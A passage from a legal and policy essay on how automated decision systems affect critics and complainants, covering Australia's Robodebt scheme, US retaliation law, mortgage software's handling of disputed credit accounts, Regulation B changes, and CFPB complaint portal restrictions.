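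These judgments also depend on how the agency gathered its evidence. According to FEDmanager's *Federal Circuit*, the court held in May 2026 that procedural errors in an investigation aren't by themselves a defense against the resulting discipline, although harmful errors in the disciplinary process can be. If software wrongly flagged a whistleblower for misconduct and an investigator followed the flag, the faulty flag alone might not be enough to overturn her discipline. She could still cite it under the first *Carr* factor to argue that the agency's evidence was weak.

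For Oguntade, the system's main drawback may be how slow it is. More than five years after VA removed him, he has won the right to have his case heard.

### Robodebt and income averaging

Australia's Robodebt scheme raised debts against people who had received welfare payments. It used income averaging, in which software spread a person's annual income, taken from tax office records, evenly over the year's 26 fortnights and compared the result with the income the person had reported each fortnight. This works only for people with steady earnings, and many people on welfare have irregular earnings.

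For example, a student might be out of work for 13 fortnights and then earn A$1,600 a fortnight for the next 13. While she is out of work, she receives a benefit of A$500 a fortnight, which falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100. (The real rules were more complicated.) She reports everything correctly and claims nothing once she has a job.

| | Weeks without work | Weeks with work |
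|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,600 |
| Averaged income per fortnight | A$800 | A$800 |
| Benefit paid per fortnight | A$500 | A$0 |
| Benefit due on averaged income | A$150 | Not claimed |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | A$350 | A$0 |

The software calculates that she owes A$4,550, although she owes nothing. To clear the debt, she has to find payslips that may be several years old. If she doesn't reply, the averaged figure stands. The scheme made recipients disprove debts the government had never established.

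The Robodebt scheme began in 2015 and ended in 2020, after the Federal Court found it unlawful in late 2019. It wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). In the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the government puts the number of victims at more than 500,000. The government settled with the victims for A$1.2 billion in 2020.

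Complaints did little to stop Robodebt. According to the prime minister's statement, ministers dismissed or ignored concerns from victims, public servants, community groups and lawyers for almost five years. Some recipients appealed to a tribunal and won, but the department didn't challenge those rulings in court, so they set no binding precedent and the software kept averaging other people's incomes. Osborne reports in *Minister, officials ignored robodebt deaths and harm* that the royal commission found that suicides linked to the scheme may have prompted reviews of the individual cases but no substantive review of the scheme.

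An appeals process can look fair in each case and still leave a faulty rule in place. A department could have counted how many debts calculated by averaging income fell or disappeared once the person produced payslips, and suspended the rule when the number was high.

### The release of critics' personal information

By January 2017 the Australian press was running many stories from people with disputed debts. Alan Tudge was then the minister for human services, whose department ran the scheme. Rachelle Miller, then his media adviser, later told the royal commission that he had asked for the files of people who appeared in the press. His office gave a newspaper details of some cases to support the argument that the critics were wrong.

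The best-known case began in February 2017, when the writer Andie Fox published an article about how the welfare agency had pursued her for a debt. The department gave a journalist information about her relationship and claims history, which he used in a column defending the agency. Her debt concerned family payments and did not come from income averaging. But she had criticized the agency's debt collection while Robodebt was in the news, and other recipients could see how the department responded.

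The department said that the law let it release the information to correct the record. Agencies sometimes need to do this. If a claimant says that nobody ever called her and the file shows nine calls, the agency can't answer her without mentioning them. But publishing details of someone's private life is also an effective way to silence other people, because most would rather accept a wrong debt than have their marriage discussed in a newspaper.

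The privacy regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, investigated Fox's case and concluded in May 2018 that the department had not broken the Privacy Act. The Act allows an agency to disclose personal information for a related purpose if the person would reasonably expect it to. Under the regulator's guidelines, someone who criticizes an organization in the media may have to expect a public reply that reveals information specifically relevant to the complaint. The federal police had also investigated the release and found no offense.

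Under this approach, the agency may disclose complainants' information because they spoke publicly, an act that ought to earn them protection. The test also depends mostly on what the agency released and whether it was relevant, and little on why the agency released it.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which heard 115 witnesses and reported in July 2023, did consider the reasons. Its report said that Tudge had abused his power by using information about recipients "to distract from and discourage commentary" about the scheme's problems, according to the Department of Social Services transcript *Minister Shorten press conference at Parliament House, Canberra*. The commission thought the conduct worse because many recipients were vulnerable and relied on his department for their income. Tudge, who had left parliament by then, rejected the finding and said he had wanted to correct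 inaccurate stories.

The commission's conclusion doesn't contradict the regulator's. The regulator ruled on one person's file, while the commission looked at how a minister had used several critics' files, and an official can abuse a power the law gives him. A royal commission is an inquiry, not a court, so its finding gave nobody a right to compensation. The royal commission referred some people to other bodies. The national anti-corruption commission, which investigated some of the referrals, made no recommendations in its final report, according to AAP, the Australian news agency.

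Good records would make such cases easier to judge. A benefits system can log who opens a claimant's file and require them to state a purpose. If the minister's press office requested critics' files within days of each critical story, whether or not the story was accurate, "correcting the record" would be a poor explanation. The department could also limit each release to the facts in dispute and require a lawyer outside the press team to approve it.

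### Suing under the First Amendment

In the United States, a citizen in Fox's position could try to sue for retaliation under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The main precedent on causation is *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977). Fred Doyle, an Ohio schoolteacher, told a radio station about his principal's memo on how teachers should dress. The school board then declined to renew his contract, citing both the call and obscene gestures he had made at students.

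The Supreme Court held that Doyle first had to show that his protected speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the decision. The board could then avoid liability by proving that it would have made the same decision without the speech. The Court didn't want a call to a radio station to save the job of a teacher whose contract would have ended anyway. Doyle eventually lost.

A First Amendment retaliation claim is structured like one under the Whistleblower Protection Act, but the rules favor the government more. The government only has to show that it more likely than not would have made the same decision without the speech, and the plaintiff must prove that the official meant to punish her for speaking. Like Title VII, First Amendment law therefore has a gap for software that harms critics by accident.

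Causation would have been easy to prove in the Robodebt cases. No department sends a journalist the file of someone who has never criticized it, so the department could not have successfully argued that it would have released the information anyway. It would have been harder to prove that the release was harmful enough to count as retaliation. Courts usually ask whether the action would deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking, and they hesitate to treat an official's public reply as retaliation because officials may also take part in public debate.

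Disclosing private information can change that. In *Bloch v. Ribar* (1998), a couple had criticized an Ohio sheriff for failing to investigate the wife's rape. They alleged that he responded by releasing intimate details of the crime at a press conference. An appeals court allowed their retaliation claim to proceed. Fox's information was much less intimate, but a judge could weigh it in the same way and also consider whether the department was really correcting an error.

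An American in Fox's position would still have trouble winning damages. People can sue state and local officials for damages over First Amendment retaliation, but the Supreme Court ruled out such suits against federal officers in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022). A critic of a federal benefits program could ask a court to order the agency to stop retaliating. She could also sue the agency under the Privacy Act of 1974 if it had intentionally broken the rules on disclosure. But the Supreme Court held in *FAA v. Cooper* (2012) that plaintiffs in such suits cannot recover damages for mental distress, which is likely to be most of the harm.

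The First Amendment also protects companies. In August 2026 a federal judge ruled that the Trump administration's attempts to punish and ban the AI company Anthropic were unlawful, according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026). The judge called these actions, including the Pentagon's designation of the company as a supply-chain risk, "illegal and baseless". In September an appeals court upheld a parallel designation under a different law. The majority accepted the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, a reason that doesn't depend on what the company had said.

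In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment doesn't protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Testing the claims process was Oguntade's job, so the First Amendment probably wouldn't protect his warnings to his supervisor. The Whistleblower Protection Act can cover such warnings, since Congress amended it in 2012 to make clear that a disclosure made in the normal course of work can be protected.

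### What Australian law offered claimants

Australia has no equivalent of the First Amendment. Its High Court has found an implied freedom of political communication in the constitution. That freedom limits what governments and parliaments may do but doesn't give individuals a right to damages.

Australia's whistleblower law wouldn't have helped Robodebt claimants either. The Public Interest Disclosure Act 2013 makes it an offense to take reprisals against a public official who has reported wrongdoing, and lets courts award compensation. It covers current and former public servants and the staff of government contractors. That would have included a clerk who reported that income averaging was unlawful, but not the student who owed nothing. The EU's protection for people who report breaches of the AI Act also depends on a connection through work.

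| Critic | Main protection | What the critic must show | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| US federal employee | Whistleblower Protection Act | The disclosure was a contributing factor | Reinstatement and back pay |
| US citizen | First Amendment | An official meant to punish protected speech | A court order, or damages from state and local officials |
| Australian public servant | Public Interest Disclosure Act | Belief or suspicion of a disclosure was part of the reason | Compensation or reinstatement |
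| Australian welfare recipient | Privacy Act | The agency wasn't allowed to release the information | Compensation through the privacy regulator |

There are reasons to treat staff differently. They can see internal evidence that outsiders can't, and their employer can easily end their careers. But a welfare recipient may depend on an agency even more than its employees do, and she can't leave it for another. She may also be the first to notice that a debt is wrong, because she knows when she was out of work.

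Claimants could try suing for misfeasance in public office, which requires proof that an official knowingly or recklessly exceeded their powers and caused harm. That would be difficult to prove for a disclosure that the privacy regulator had already allowed. Robodebt victims made this kind of claim over the debts themselves, and in 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million to settle their case. Neither that settlement nor the earlier one was meant to compensate critics for the release of their files.

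Since June 2025 Australians have also been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy. This might have suited Fox better than a complaint to the regulator, but the law exempts government agencies that carry out their functions in good faith. A critic would therefore probably have to prove that the agency wasn't honestly trying to correct the record, so the case would again depend on an official's motive.

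## Mortgage software and borrowers who dispute a debt

When Americans dispute a debt on their credit report, the dispute becomes part of the data that mortgage software reads. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) limits what a lender may do with the dispute. The Act is best known for banning discrimination by race, sex and age, but it also bans retaliation. Under 15 U.S.C. 1691(a)(3), a creditor may not discriminate against applicants because they have "in good faith exercised any right under this chapter". The chapter is the Consumer Credit Protection Act, which includes the Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA), the Fair Debt Collection Practices Act (FDCPA) and the Truth in Lending Act.

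The ban applies to "any aspect of a credit transaction", which could include an interest rate or a long delay. A bank clearly violates the ban if it refuses a customer a loan because she once sued it over hidden charges. It is less clear whether the ban protects a customer who has only filled in a dispute form.

### How a dispute changes a credit score

Suppose a borrower who wants a mortgage finds a $1,200 phone bill listed as unpaid on her credit report. She paid it last year, so she disputes it with the collection agency. If the agency keeps reporting the debt to credit bureaus, the FCRA requires it to note the dispute. Companies do this with standard codes such as XB, according to the law firm BCLP's *Use of Compliance Condition Codes*. Other codes mark accounts that used to be in dispute, so a record of the dispute can remain after it ends.

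The code can also change her score. According to *Handling of Collections and Disputed Accounts* (2013), a letter to lenders from the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), the credit score used in HUD's mortgage program leaves out disputed accounts. Leaving out an unpaid bill will usually raise a score, while omitting an old account with a perfect record could lower it.

Lenders distrust disputes because disputing a bad debt can raise a borrower's credit score. National Mortgage Professional's *HUD Now Requires Many Credit Report Disputes Resolved* attributes the strict rules of the early 2010s to this effect. Stacey Sprain, in *HUD Issues Formal Guidance for Disputed Credit Tradelines*, warned that disputes can create "artificial credit scores". If lenders ignored the dispute codes on credit reports, a borrower could raise his score by disputing all his bad debts the week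 before he applied for a mortgage.

Credit reports contain many mistakes. In a 2012 Federal Trade Commission study, 26% of consumers who checked their reports found at least one potentially material error, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. About 5% found errors whose correction would have moved them into a higher score tier. A lender can't tell from a dispute code alone whether the borrower is trying to correct a real error or inflate their score.

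### Fannie Mae calculates the risk twice

Fannie Mae is a government-backed company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its program, Desktop Underwriter (DU), tells lenders whether a loan meets its standards. Fannie Mae's *DU Credit Report Analysis* (2025) sets out what happens when a report contains disputed accounts:

1. DU assesses the loan with every account included. If it approves the loan, the lender doesn't have to do anything about the disputes.
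2. If DU doesn't approve the loan, it assesses the loan again without the disputed accounts.
3. If it approves the loan this time, the lender must find out whether the debts belong to the borrower and whether the report is accurate and complete.

The borrower with the phone bill would pass the third step by showing that she paid it. A father whose report lists a debt of his son, who has the same name, would also pass. But a borrower who disputes a late payment on his mortgage and has no evidence that he paid on time can't use the second approval. The lender may still be able to assess his loan by hand, which is called manual underwriting.

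The first run is close to a replay test, because it treats the debts as if nobody had disputed them. If the loan passes, the dispute has done no harm. If it fails, a borrower who had not disputed anything would have failed too, and the disputing borrower gets another chance in the second run. DU's procedure therefore shouldn't leave her worse off for disputing a debt. A copy of the rule in *Fannie Mae Guidelines*, on Homebuyer.com, had the same text in September 2026.

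The rules for manual underwriting protect lenders less. If a credit bureau confirms that disputed information is wrong but can't correct it in time, the lender must ignore the credit score and review the borrower's history instead, according to Fannie Mae's *Accuracy of Credit Information in a Credit Report* (2017). A lender can also use manual underwriting when errors have led DU to reject a loan. But under Fannie Mae's *Erroneous Credit Report Data* (2015), such a loan doesn't get DU's limited waiver, which relieves lenders of some responsibility for defects found later. The lender therefore takes on more risk by lending to a borrower who was right about the error, and may prefer to make her wait until the bureau corrects it.

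### The FHA sends larger disputes to an underwriter

The Federal Housing Administration (FHA), a part of HUD, insures mortgages, often for borrowers with weaker credit. Its TOTAL scorecard rates each application "Accept" or "Refer", and a human underwriter reviews each "Refer". If a borrower disputes derogatory accounts with a combined balance of $1,000 or more, the lender must change an "Accept" to a "Refer".

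| Disputed account | Counts toward the $1,000 |
|---|---|
| Debt in collection, or one the creditor has written off | Yes |
| Account with a late payment in the last 24 months | Yes |
| Medical debt | No |
| Identity theft or unauthorized use, if the borrower has documents | No |
| Account with no balance, or one the borrower is paying as agreed | No |

This rule dates from October 2013. Guidance from 2011, which some websites still describe, exempted disputes more than two years old on accounts under $500. A 2012 letter would have made many borrowers pay off disputed debts or start a payment plan, which the FHA no longer requires. The August 12, 2026, edition of HUD's handbook keeps the $1,000 limit, according to *FHA Mortgage Guidelines on Credit Disputes*, by the mortgage company Gustan Cho.

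The limit can lead to different treatment for two borrowers with the same finances. Suppose each has a $1,200 phone bill in collection, and TOTAL accepts both. A borrower who disputed the bill must write a letter, send evidence and wait for an underwriter, who may still approve the loan, while one who never questioned it doesn't have to explain it. Although ECOA's list of adverse actions covers only refusing or revoking credit and changing its terms, extra paperwork is still an "aspect of a credit transaction", and a buyer can lose the house if the delay is long enough.

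In HUD's *Collections and Disputed Accounts* (2013), the FHA justifies the rule by saying that disputed accounts are generally missing from the credit data. That is a sensible reason to check an "Accept", but the lender has to make the check even when the missing debt would not change the result. Fannie Mae's method avoids these unnecessary checks, though the FHA may find it hard to copy because the score that TOTAL receives already excludes disputed accounts.

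Lenders may also set stricter rules. Gustan Cho tells borrowers that some lenders require every dispute to be removed, even those the FHA would allow to stay.

### Five disputes and a home equity loan

In August 2017, John Kolodzinski applied to Pentagon Federal Credit Union (PenFed) for a loan secured by his home. His credit report listed five disputed accounts, which he said he had disputed in good faith because of his creditors' misconduct. On August 18, PenFed suspended his application and told him it would not proceed until he removed all five disputes. He had removed them by early September. His credit score then fell below PenFed's minimum, and PenFed rejected his application on September 22.

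In *Kolodzinski v. Pentagon Federal Credit Union* (2018), the plaintiff sued under section 1691(a)(3). The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin dismissed the case for two reasons.

Judge J. P. Stadtmueller held first that Kolodzinski had not exercised a "right". In his view, the FCRA and the FDCPA impose duties on creditors and credit bureaus, such as investigating a dispute or noting it on the report. The consumer's right is to sue if they fail to perform those duties, and Kolodzinski had not sued anyone. The judge contrasted him with the borrower in *Owens v. Magee Financial Service* (1979), whose lender agreed to a new loan only after she agreed to drop or settle her Truth in Lending claims against it.

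This reading is hard to reconcile with the FCRA, which requires an official summary of consumers' rights to describe "the right of a consumer to dispute information" in a credit file (15 U.S.C. 1681g(c)). A lender that rejects someone because of a credit report must also tell them of their right to dispute the report's accuracy. The judge discussed neither provision. His reading also gives borrowers a reason to go to court first, because it protects them if they sue but not if they use the free dispute procedure. US job discrimination law, by contrast, protects an employee who merely complains to her manager about discrimination.

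Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a blog that credits PenFed's lawyers by name, concludes from the case that a lender's duties are not necessarily a borrower's rights. That is true of some duties, such as filing reports with a regulator. But most lawyers would say a consumer has a right to a credit bureau's investigation, because the bureau's duty arises when that particular consumer asks, and she can sue if the bureau ignores her.

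The judge's second reason came from Regulation B, the federal rules that implement ECOA. An official comment lets creditors restrict the kinds of credit history they consider, if they do so "without regard to sex, marital status, or any other prohibited basis". PenFed required dispute-free reports from every applicant, so the judge saw no discrimination.

However, the second reason depends on the first, because Regulation B's definition of "prohibited basis" includes the good-faith exercise of a right under the Consumer Credit Protection Act. If disputing a debt is such a right, PenFed's policy imposed a restriction on a prohibited basis, and applying it to everyone was no defense. An employer who fired every worker who filed a discrimination charge couldn't defend the policy by showing that it made no exceptions.

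One trial judge's decision doesn't bind other courts, so a borrower elsewhere could raise both objections. She would still have to deal with causation.

### Would he have got the loan without the disputes?

The judge noted in a footnote that Kolodzinski might be complaining about either the denial or PenFed's refusal to consider his application until he removed the disputes. PenFed had a lawful reason for the denial, which was the low score. For the refusal, the court had to ask whether PenFed's reason was unlawful. The judge assumed that a borrower can sue over such a refusal, but noted a Senate report that described the ban as aimed at "retaliatory credit denials or terminations".

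The opinion doesn't give his scores. Suppose that PenFed's minimum was 680 and that he had these:

| State of the credit report | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes marked, debts left out | 700 | Suspended |
| Disputes withdrawn, debts counted | 650 | Denied |
| Debts investigated and deleted as errors | 700 | High enough for a loan |

A simple replay test would remove the disputes and arrive at 650. PenFed would still have denied the loan, so the disputes were not a but-for cause of the denial. But this assumes that the borrower owed the debts, which he disputed. If the debts were errors, the fair comparison is the last row, and PenFed's demand may be why he didn't get the loan. Someone therefore has to check the debts before choosing a comparison. The courier who contested her suspension raised a similar problem, because a careless replay would have undone the correction along with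 her request for a review.

PenFed had a respectable argument, since the first score left out five accounts and a lender that relied on it might have lent to someone who couldn't repay. Kolodzinski complained that he had to give up his disputes to get an answer, and that doing so gave PenFed its reason to refuse him. His case is uncomfortably close to *Owens*, except that he gave up disputes rather than a lawsuit and didn't get a loan.

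Fannie Mae's procedure deals with both concerns. PenFed could have left the disputes in place, estimated the risk with and without the five debts, and asked for evidence once it saw that the debts affected the result. That would have taken staff time, and some borrowers would have had no documents to show. But borrowers who could prove an error could have done so before PenFed counted the debt against them.

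### Regulation B after July 2026

In April 2026 the CFPB removed disparate impact from Regulation B, effective July 21. Lenders had previously risked liability under the regulation for a neutral rule that harmed a protected group more than others, even if they didn't intend the harm. Because having exercised a credit right was a prohibited basis under Regulation B, people who disputed debts could at least argue that a neutral rule harmed them disproportionately. On paper, this protection was broader than Title VII's, which doesn't extend disparate impact to complainants.

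Suppose an online lender's model ignores dispute codes but subtracts 15 points if a credit file has changed three or more times in 90 days, because such borrowers have defaulted more often. The phone bill causes three changes when the collection agency adds the XB code, later corrects the balance, and then removes the code. The borrower's score on the lender's own scale falls from 703 to 688, below the cut-off of 700, and the program rejects her.

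Before July, a borrower could have tried to show that the rule rejected people with recent disputes far more often than similar borrowers without them, but the regulation no longer supports that claim. If people of one race disputed errors more often than others, they would also find it harder to challenge the rule as race discrimination.

She could still win by proving intent. When the CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, it accepted that a neutral-looking criterion can be unlawful if a lender deliberately uses it as a proxy. She would need evidence such as an email in which an analyst recommended counting file changes to screen out people who dispute debts. A test report that warned of this effect would help but might not be enough, because a lender can know about an effect without intending it.

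Another argument relies on the wording of ECOA. The Act bans discrimination "on the basis of" race or sex, but it bans discrimination "because" an applicant has used her rights. In *Bostock*, the Supreme Court treated "because of" as a test of but-for causation. The borrower would have had 703 points without the dispute, so she could argue that the lender rejected her because of the dispute. She wouldn't need statistics about other borrowers, and the end of disparate impact wouldn't affect her claim.

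The difference between the two phrases is probably too small to decide the case. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), an FCRA case, the Supreme Court also read "based on" as requiring but-for causation. ECOA puts the word "discriminate" before both phrases, and a court could read that word as requiring intent under either one. The lender would argue, like the order picker's employer, that it treated all file changes alike and didn't know what had caused hers. Section 1691(a)(3) doesn't mention knowledge, but courts often borrow Title VII's methods for credit cases and might require it.

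Her claim would be much simpler if the model subtracted points for the XB code itself, because the lender would then be treating disputes differently on purpose, whether or not anyone resented them. The lender would have to argue that a dispute isn't a "right", as in *Kolodzinski*, or that she hadn't disputed the debt in good faith.

### Challenges to the new rule

Congress hasn't changed ECOA, and since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a judge could still find that the Act covers disparate impact. The CFPB has a decent textual argument against that reading, because ECOA lacks the kind of language about effects that the Supreme Court relied on when it recognized disparate impact in employment and housing law.

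On October 29, 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB in federal court in Massachusetts. They object to a rule that removes or narrows three protections in Regulation B, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from the National Consumer Law Center. The center and the Legal Defense Fund represent the plaintiffs. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* describes this as the second lawsuit against the rule.

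Even if the plaintiffs win, borrowers whom lenders reject in the meantime may get nothing. Under 15 U.S.C. 1691e(e), a lender that follows an official CFPB rule in good faith isn't liable for doing so, even if a court later strikes the rule down. That defense wouldn't cover deliberate punishment, because the new rule doesn't permit it.

Other federal agencies are unlikely to fill the gap. In August the FTC also stopped enforcing disparate impact claims (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*). Some states are moving the other way. New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule, which the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to block, arguing that it pushes lenders toward race-conscious decisions (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). But New Jersey's discrimination law protects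 people by characteristics such as race and sex, so it probably wouldn't help someone who has only disputed a phone bill.

### Reasons for a denial

ECOA gives rejected borrowers a right to know why they were rejected, while Title VII gives dismissed workers no such right. A lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If it refuses credit, it must give specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Under Regulation B, the lender can't just say that she failed its internal standards or didn't reach the required score.

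For scoring systems, the official comments on Regulation B also require the lender to give reasons that the system actually scored. The lender may not leave out a main reason because its link to creditworthiness would puzzle the applicant. The online lender would therefore have to tell the borrower that recent changes to her credit file counted against her, and she could then work out that her dispute had caused them. By contrast, a courier under the Platform Work Directive has to ask for this kind of information about the program that assigns her jobs.

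The lender needs to design the model so that someone writing these notices can identify which fields lowered a particular score, even if the model combines hundreds of them. A label such as "credit file characteristics" would hide the connection to the dispute and probably wouldn't be specific enough.

The duty to give reasons for a denial works less well when a lender suspends an application, as PenFed did. The lender hasn't denied anything yet, so it can tell the applicant that her file is incomplete without giving reasons. If she refuses to withdraw her disputes and gives up on the loan, she may never receive any. If she withdraws them and her score falls, an accurate denial notice will list the unpaid debts but not the demand to withdraw the disputes, which put those debts back into her score. To find the policy, a supervisor would need the log of suspended applications and the lenders'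 messages to those borrowers, because the denial notices wouldn't show it.

Regulation B generally requires lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months, but a borrower has five years to sue. If she sues in the fourth year, the lender may have deleted the first credit report, which still contained her disputes. ECOA doesn't shift the burden of proof to the lender, so the missing report would mostly hurt her case.

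## Limits on people who complain often: US credit complaints and EU platform rules

The borrower with the paid phone bill may have to complain several times before it disappears from her credit report. She can dispute it with the collection agency and with each of the three national credit bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. If that fails, she can complain to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) about all four companies. Her complaint record then looks much like that of a man who disputes debts he owes, hoping that the bureaus will delete some. The people who run a complaint system have good reasons to stop him, and the easiest way is to count how often each person has complained.

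Retaliation law does little to protect a consumer whose record of complaints is counted against her next one. ECOA applies to lenders, not credit bureaus. The harm also arises inside the complaint process, where everyone has complained, so her treatment can't be compared with that of people who haven't. Whether her record may be used this way therefore depends mostly on the rules for handling complaints, which in the US come from the FCRA and the CFPB.

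### Who sends five million complaints

The CFPB forwards each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to answer and may take up to 60. The company can grant relief, explain why it won't, or give an "administrative response", which returns the complaint without addressing its substance. Companies may use this response for duplicates, suspected fraud and complaints from unauthorized third parties.

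Complaints about credit reports rose from more than 150,000 in 2019 to more than five million in 2025, according to a June 2026 statement by the CFPB. The agency blames several overlapping causes:

- credit repair companies that use the portal as a business tool
- social media influencers who urge their followers to complain
- AI tools that act on a consumer's behalf
- new businesses that dispute accurate information to raise credit scores

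The statement doesn't estimate how much of the growth each cause explains. The number of complaints also overstates the number of people complaining. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), a consumer can name up to four companies in one submission, so the borrower's one submission would add four complaints to the total. The report counts 5.8 million credit reporting complaints in 2025, 5.1 million of them about the three national bureaus.

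Consumer advocates think most of the complaints are genuine. The National Consumer Law Center's *Comments re changes to CFPB complaint intake form* (2026) point out that companies flagged only about 3% of credit reporting complaints in 2024 as possibly coming from unauthorized third parties. This figure probably underestimates abuse, because a credit repair company that poses as its client is hard to spot.

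The outcomes don't show how many complaints were justified either. The three bureaus closed 2.1 million complaints with non-monetary relief in 2025, usually a change to a credit report, up from 1.3 million in 2024. Millions of these complaints may have been justified, but a bureau also records relief when it deletes a real debt because the creditor didn't reply, and the CFPB found that companies had been using the category in different ways.

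### From a letter to a code

Suppose the borrower sends Equifax a two-page letter and a bank statement showing she paid the phone bill. Equifax reduces her letter to one or two standard codes, such as "not his/hers" or "claims inaccurate information", and sends them to the collection agency through e-OSCAR, a network that the credit bureaus own. Equifax can also add a short comment and attach her documents. The agency compares the form with its own records and sends back a code that confirms, changes or deletes the debt.

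The FCRA gives the bureau 30 days to investigate a dispute, or 45 in some cases. The bureau must pass on all relevant information and delete anything it can't verify. Codes let it handle millions of disputes and work well enough for a misspelled name, but they work badly when the collection agency's own records are wrong. If the agency's database still lists the bill as unpaid and nobody opens the bank statement, the agency will confirm the error. The National Consumer Law Center compares bureaus that defer to creditors in this way to "a judge who always rules for the defendant".

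Boilerplate letters from consumers are one of the industry's main reasons for suspecting abuse, but the bureaus' answers to complaints can be just as standardized. In its *Annual report of credit and consumer reporting complaints* (2025), the CFPB tracked nearly identical responses that a bureau had sent more than 1,000 times.

### When a bureau may call a dispute frivolous

Under 15 U.S.C. 1681i(a)(3), a bureau may stop investigating if it reasonably determines that a dispute is "frivolous or irrelevant", for example because the consumer hasn't given enough information. It then has five business days to tell her why and what information it needs.

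The provision doesn't mention how many disputes a person has filed. Under 2011 Federal Trade Commission staff guidance, a bureau should assume a dispute is genuine unless it has evidence to the contrary. That evidence can be a letter that disputes every item in a file without explaining why, or a batch of similar letters that suggests a credit repair company is telling its clients to dispute everything. A bureau also doesn't have to reinvestigate a repeated dispute unless the consumer adds evidence or her circumstances have changed.

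A record of complaining can therefore count against the next dispute, but only in narrow circumstances. If the borrower disputes the phone bill again without new information, the bureau can rely on its first investigation. But if she then disputes a late payment wrongly listed on her report, the bureau has to investigate it as it would for anyone else.

This approach is fair only if the bureau properly investigated the first dispute. If nobody looked at her bank statement, the bureau would be dismissing her second dispute as a repeat of one it never properly investigated. Before software rejects a dispute as a duplicate, it could check whether anyone opened the evidence the first time. Similar wording has also become weaker evidence of a credit repair scheme, because people who ask the same chatbot for help may send similar letters.

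### The CFPB's changes in February and June 2026

On February 4, 2026, the CFPB placed three pages of warnings before its complaint form. Consumers must first dispute an error with the credit bureau and then wait 45 days, unless the dispute ends sooner (Banking Dive, 2026). They must also attest that they have done this and that their complaint is true. If a bureau reports that there was no earlier dispute, the CFPB will stop processing the complaint. The first page is partly in capital letters and includes the warning that "premature submissions slow down the system", according to Bloomberg Law's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026).

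The CFPB announced more changes on June 24 (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*, 2026). People who open an online account must now verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and third parties must disclose their involvement. The agency is considering two further administrative responses. One would let bureaus return complaints from people who hadn't disputed the error first. The other would apply when a user "appears to be abusing the complaint process".

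The complaints a consumer needs to pass the first test could count against her under the second. The borrower has to dispute the phone bill with each bureau before she uses the portal, and those disputes add to the record that might later make her look abusive.

The credit bureaus base their case on accuracy. Dan Smith, who heads their trade group, the Consumer Data Industry Association, describes "credit washing", in which people label accurate debts as identity theft to get them deleted, which misleads lenders. False complaints also take time away from real ones. Joann Needleman, a lawyer for the financial industry, says in National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt* that real disputes are "getting lost in the shuffle".

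Consumer groups reply that no law requires people to dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. The 2010 Act that created the CFPB requires it to respond to complaints and doesn't mention disputes with credit bureaus. The FCRA requires the CFPB to forward complaints from people who have already disputed an error, but it doesn't forbid anyone else from complaining. The groups' argument seems right on the wording of the two statutes. The CFPB has a better argument that it may set reasonable procedures and deal first with people who have tried the bureau, but that wouldn't justify refusing complaints from everyone else.

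The prior-dispute rule is also a poor fit for many complaints. Thirty percent of credit reporting complaints in 2024 were about improper use of a report, for example by a company that had no right to see it, and the FCRA's dispute procedure isn't meant for those. Another 15,868 people complained in 2025 that they had trouble submitting a dispute or getting information about one, so some of them couldn't have met the requirement to dispute first. The National Consumer Law Center reports in *Despite new hurdles, consumers should continue to submit complaints* (2026) that the warnings appear even before complaints about mortgages or debt collectors. The law firm Cooley, in *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal*, reads the text as covering only errors on credit reports. Both could be right, and a person with a mortgage problem might still give up at the first page.

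The trade group had also asked for limits on the number of complaints from one phone number or internet address, but the June statement didn't adopt them. Such limits would affect people who share a phone or use a library computer, and victims of identity theft, who may need to complain about dozens of accounts. Even a debt collector, Dean Kaplan, told National Mortgage News that a limit per phone number would punish people with complicated debts and do little about bad actors.

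The proposed abuse category may be the most important change. The CFPB has not defined it or, according to the National Consumer Law Center's *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, given any information about how it would tell abuse from legitimate concerns. If the credit bureaus decide who is abusing the process, they will be judging people who are complaining about them.

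### Signs that genuine complaints get stuck

Two comparisons in the CFPB's reports suggest that companies' screens are unreliable. The reports don't measure how many genuine complaints companies screen out, which would require investigating a sample of the returned complaints.

From 2024 to mid-2025, about 90% of consumers who complained of errors or poor investigations said they had already disputed the problem with the credit bureau. Equifax confirmed a prior dispute for only about 37% of such complaints and TransUnion for about 30%. Experian's rate matched the consumers' figure in 2024 and was higher in nearly every month after that.

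Some consumers surely tick the box without having disputed anything. But people have no obvious reason to mislead Equifax and TransUnion far more often than Experian, so much of the gap probably comes from how the bureaus keep records or define a dispute. If TransUnion could return every complaint for which it found no earlier dispute, it would return about 700 of every 1,000, including at least 600 from people who say they disputed the error first.

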